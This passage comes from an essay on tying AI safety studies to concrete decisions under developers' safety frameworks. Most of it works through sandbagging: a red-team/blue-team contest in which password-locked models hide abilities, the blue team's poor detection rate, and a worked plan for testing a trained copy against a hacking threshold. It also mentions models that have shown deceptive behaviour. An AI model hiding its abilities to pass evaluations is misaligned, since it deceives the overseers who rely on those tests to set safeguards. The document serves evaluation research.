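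In academic research, by contrast, few safety papers focus on dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming or methods for controlling untrustworthy models. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found only 28 such papers among the 2,182 on AI safety. Silva also asserts that company frameworks determine which evaluations get built, but doesn't test this, and the count gives it little support. A quarter of the safety papers were about red-teaming or safeguards, which frameworks call for, but researchers had many other reasons to study jailbreaks. The count also leaves out system cards and reports on organisations' own websites, where many evaluations appear.

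*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the list of dangerous capabilities in the EU's code of practice. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This is a good reason not to rely on general benchmarks as evidence about those triggers, but it is weak evidence that evaluation teams ignored these capabilities, because most of the six benchmarks are years older than the code. The paper also left out the SecureBio tests, which its own survey lists among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

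None of this shows how much effect the commitments had. The people who worried about biological weapons in 2023 helped write the frameworks and designed the tests, and they might have designed the same tests without the frameworks. METR helped write the first RSP and later studied the questions that RSPs raise. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies' safety papers concentrate on testing, evaluation and alignment. That would be expected if frameworks guided the research, but a company that simply wanted its products to work would publish much the same papers.

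A better test would compare research on a topic before and after a company removed it from its framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk in April 2025 and kept cybersecurity. If its persuasion research then fell sharply, but persuasion research at companies that had never listed the risk didn't, the framework probably mattered. Even then, OpenAI might have dropped the topic because its staff had already lost interest.

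### From a decision back to a study

A researcher can work through the following steps before collecting any data. For most studies this should take an afternoon and a few emails.

1. Name the decision and the person who takes it. "Informing policymakers" isn't a decision. Whether to release a particular model in March with its ordinary safeguards is one.
2. Find the trigger that applies and how sure the decision-maker has to be. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their possible effects in the real world, so the researcher may have to ask the company how it makes that link.
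3. List the results the study could produce, including an unclear result and a study that doesn't finish.
4. Next to each result, write the action that it should lead to.
5. Estimate the follow-through probability for each action, and also the chance that the decision-maker would take that action without the study. What the same people did about an equally burdensome response is probably the best guide.
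6. Check that the result will arrive in time for someone to read it and act. The trial with 153 novices, for example, came out after newer models had replaced the ones it tested.
7. If every result leads to the same action, drop the study or redesign it.

The second step takes more than mentioning a framework. *PaperBench* (2025) presents its test, in which an AI agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, as a measure for thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the three companies ask different questions about AI research, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) shows. Anthropic asks whether two years of progress now fit into one. For its High level, OpenAI asks whether a model is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind is concerned with models that could significantly accelerate AI development.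 An agent's score on 20 papers is useful background for all three questions, but it could settle one only if the company had agreed on a pass mark.

By contrast, METR's autumn study at Anthropic estimated the quantity used in the company's trigger, the pace of progress. The measurement also has to be precise enough to separate results that lead to different actions, unlike the staff survey that METR (2026) criticised. If the trigger is a doubling, a survey that can't distinguish a 1.5-fold increase from a 2.5-fold one is no help in deciding whether to act.

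### A study of whether a model hides its abilities

Suppose a team is worried about sandbagging and writes this proposal:

> We will test several frontier models for signs that they hide dangerous abilities, using a range of detection methods. We will report how often the models appear to underperform and discuss what this means for developers and policymakers.

A funder might well accept the proposal. But suppose the team reports that two of six models showed some signs of underperforming. A developer could reasonably call this a warning or a false alarm, and the proposal doesn't identify a decision that depends on which it is.

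More careful wording wouldn't fix every problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team, which had to work out which models were which.

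With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team was right about one model out of five. It missed one of the two models with something hidden and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, still slightly worse than guessing.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging that might be there.

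A developer can follow that advice without knowing whether its model is sandbagging. So if the decision is how to test the model's abilities, the proposed study fails the seventh step, because the developer should train a copy of the model and test it again whether or not the study finds sandbagging.

The team can redesign the study around the new test. Imagine a developer whose framework requires stricter safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model can solve fewer than half of a certain kind of hacking task. Its new model has solved 38 percent, so it plans to release the model with ordinary safeguards. The new plan reads:

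> The developer will decide on 15 March whether to release the model with its ordinary safeguards. By 1 March, we will train a copy of the release version on one correct solution and test the copy on 400 new tasks. If it solves 180 or fewer, the developer may use its ordinary safeguards. If it solves more than 180, if we have not finished, or if the training fails our check, the developer will add its stricter safeguards before release.

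The cut-off is below half because the result has a margin of error. A copy that solves 180 of 400 tasks scores 45 percent, plus or minus just under 5 points, so the whole range is below 50 percent. If it solved 181, the range would include 50 percent.

The number of tasks matters mainly for models that are somewhat below the threshold:

| | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks the copy can solve and still be cleared | 40 | 180 |
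| Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 50 percent | about 3 percent | about 3 percent |
| Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 43 percent | about 31 percent | about 80 percent |

Both versions are equally good at catching a model right at the threshold. But the smaller one would trigger stricter safeguards for most models with a true rate of 43 percent, even though those models don't need them. So a developer has good reason to run the extra 300 tasks.

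The plan includes a check because the training might not work on this particular model. The team trains another copy to hide its ability unless it is given a password. To confirm that this copy is hiding its ability, the team can use the contest's rule, which requires the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points on 100 questions. The gain must also be statistically significant on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the password changed the outcome. A 10-point gain counts if the password fixes 15 answers and spoils 5, but not if it fixes 25 and spoils 15, because an erratic model could easily produce the second result. The team then trains this copy on one correct solution, and the training passes the check if it brings the score to within 5 points of the score with the password.

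Passing the check is only partly reassuring. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities to serve their own goals. All of their sandbagging models also came from one base model, and their tests had clear right answers.

The trained copy might also do better because it learned something in training, even if the original had no hidden ability. That matters fairly little for this decision. If one example is enough to make the model good at hacking, the developer should want to know, and the response is a set of safeguards the developer already has. If the response were a year's delay, the team would need to find out why the score had gone up.

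Suppose the team thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the copy will solve more than 180 tasks. If it does, the team guesses there is an 80 percent chance that the developer would add the stricter safeguards, compared with 10 percent without the study. The study then has roughly a 10 percent chance of changing the safeguards. That seems enough to justify a couple of weeks' work by three or four people, but not a year's work.

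An outside team may not be allowed to train the model. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that needs only a record of the model's performance, but develops it in a highly simplified setting. The blue team's score of one out of five suggests that outsiders without training access should persuade the developer to run the training or choose another question.

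Detecting sandbagging could still matter a great deal for other decisions. For example, a developer that wants to use the model to monitor its other models should care whether it is deceptive, regardless of how good it is at hacking. That decision would need a separate study with its own cut-off and date.

### Where nobody has made a commitment

Many studies have no trigger to aim at. The researcher can then ask whoever will take the decision to sign a short memo before the data arrive. Suppose a government testing institute accepts the scores that developers report from their own tests, and a team plans to check whether training raises the scores of five models. The memo might read:

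> On 1 June the institute will decide whether to keep accepting developers' scores as they are. If training on one example raises the scores of two or more of the five models by at least 10 points, we will require scores from trained copies starting 1 September. If only one model's score rises that much, we will pay for a study of five more models. If none do, we will change nothing, which is also what we would do without this study. We will publish this memo with the results and explain any departure from it.

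The sentence about what the institute would do without the study may be the most useful one, though it is easy to leave out. If the director had written that the institute already planned to require trained copies from September, the team could have skipped the study.

The person who signs the commitment should have the authority to order the response, which a friendly contact in the research department usually lacks. It also helps to leave a copy with someone outside the organisation, so that a record remains if the director loses the memo.

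Some decision-makers will refuse, sometimes in good faith. An official may have no legal power to promise anything, or may not trust the team to do the study properly. The team can address that distrust by adding that the memo applies only if an independent reviewer confirms that the team followed its plan. It can also ask for less, such as a promise to discuss the result by a certain date and publish the reasons for whatever the decision-maker then decides. If the decision-maker won't agree even to that, the team has learned something about the follow-through probability from just a conversation.

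Memos could also distort which questions get studied. A company will sign most readily when it expects a reassuring answer, so a team that studies only questions companies will sign a memo about could spend years confirming that there is no problem. It is safer to choose the question first and then ask a company to sign.

### Why preregistration isn't enough

Researchers in many fields *preregister* their studies. Before they see their results, they publicly file the outcomes they will measure, and often the analysis they will use, so that they can't go looking for a flattering result afterwards. This fixes what the researchers will do with the data, but it doesn't commit anyone else to act on the result.

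The laboratory trial with novices shows both the value and the limits of preregistration. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome, and they found no significant difference between the groups with and without AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3 percent of the time. A team without a registered outcome could have presented this as its main finding. Hong and colleagues reported it as a secondary result, so readers could judge how much weight to give it.

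But no developer had registered what it would do if the AI group did much better or if the two groups did about the same, so each reader had to decide what the result meant for policy.

A memo without preregistration has the opposite weakness. Suppose the trained copy in the hacking study solves 185 tasks. Someone at the developer could then decide that five of them were faulty, lowering the count to 180 and clearing the model. The team can prevent this by preregistering its rule for excluding tasks. It makes sense to file the two documents together, with the researchers signing one and the decision-maker the other.

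Some journals go further and use *registered reports*, agreeing to publish a study based on its plan, whatever it finds. This is a sort of if-then commitment, but it binds only the editor, so the developer can still ignore the paper.

### Promises that nobody made at the time

Researchers have already made many findings about AI that nobody had promised to act on. One proposal is for developers to handle these findings with "retroactive" commitments, by doing now what they would have promised to do if they had written if-then commitments a few years ago.

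The proposal describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. Nobody knows what protections would be adequate, so the proposal concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on some and the companies have put them in place. According to the proposal, people could dispute whether the models really met each condition, but this doesn't matter because companies should pause when a model looks *potentially* dangerous.

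The proposal identifies a real problem, which is that people get used to things. A finding that would have shocked researchers in 2020 can become a routine paragraph in a system card by 2026, without anyone having shown that it is harmless. Asking what people would once have promised to do about such a finding is a way to notice this change.

A retroactive commitment is a much weaker basis for action, because the person writing it already knows what happened. They can pick behaviours that models have or haven't shown, depending on whether they want a pause. Preregistration exists to prevent the same problem in data analysis. People who had actually made the commitment in 2020 would probably also have changed their minds about some triggers for good reasons, as Anthropic did in 2024 about models that can copy themselves.

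Dated statements are better evidence than imagined ones. For example, the forecasters who followed the novice trial recorded how much a strikingly positive trial would raise their estimate of the danger. If such a trial happens, anyone can compare their reaction with what they recorded. A developer without a record of this kind could take a finding it already has and write down what it has learned since 2020 that makes the finding less worrying. "It happened and nothing terrible followed" would be a poor answer for a behaviour that is dangerous only in more capable models. The developer could then commit to a response if the next model does something worse.

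### Research that shouldn't wait for a trigger

The seven steps don't suit exploratory work, because nobody can list its possible results in advance. More than a third of the safety papers in Silva's count are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and very few of them could have named a release decision. Exploratory work does supply the methods that later studies use. After the sandbagging contest ended, Taylor and colleagues tried several more detection methods on models whose secrets they already knew. They caution that success under those conditions isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won, but a method that looks promising there is a good candidate for a study with a cut-off.

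Commitments also cover only the risks that somebody thought to list. Silva points out that most frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination, although researchers have documented it in systems already in use, including a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which sends unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. A researcher who dropped every study without a matching trigger would drop nearly all research on discrimination. But this research often has an obvious decision-maker, such as a hospital choosing an algorithm, and a memo would suit that decision well.

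Finally, some findings matter because they show that a trigger or its test is wrong. In the novice trial, the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. This suggests that testing whether models can get the cloning step right would give earlier warning than another general biology quiz, which most models now pass, even though the trial didn't show that any model had met a threshold. Whoever writes the next version of the framework decides how to act on such a finding, and the researcher can ask them in advance what result would persuade them to replace a test.
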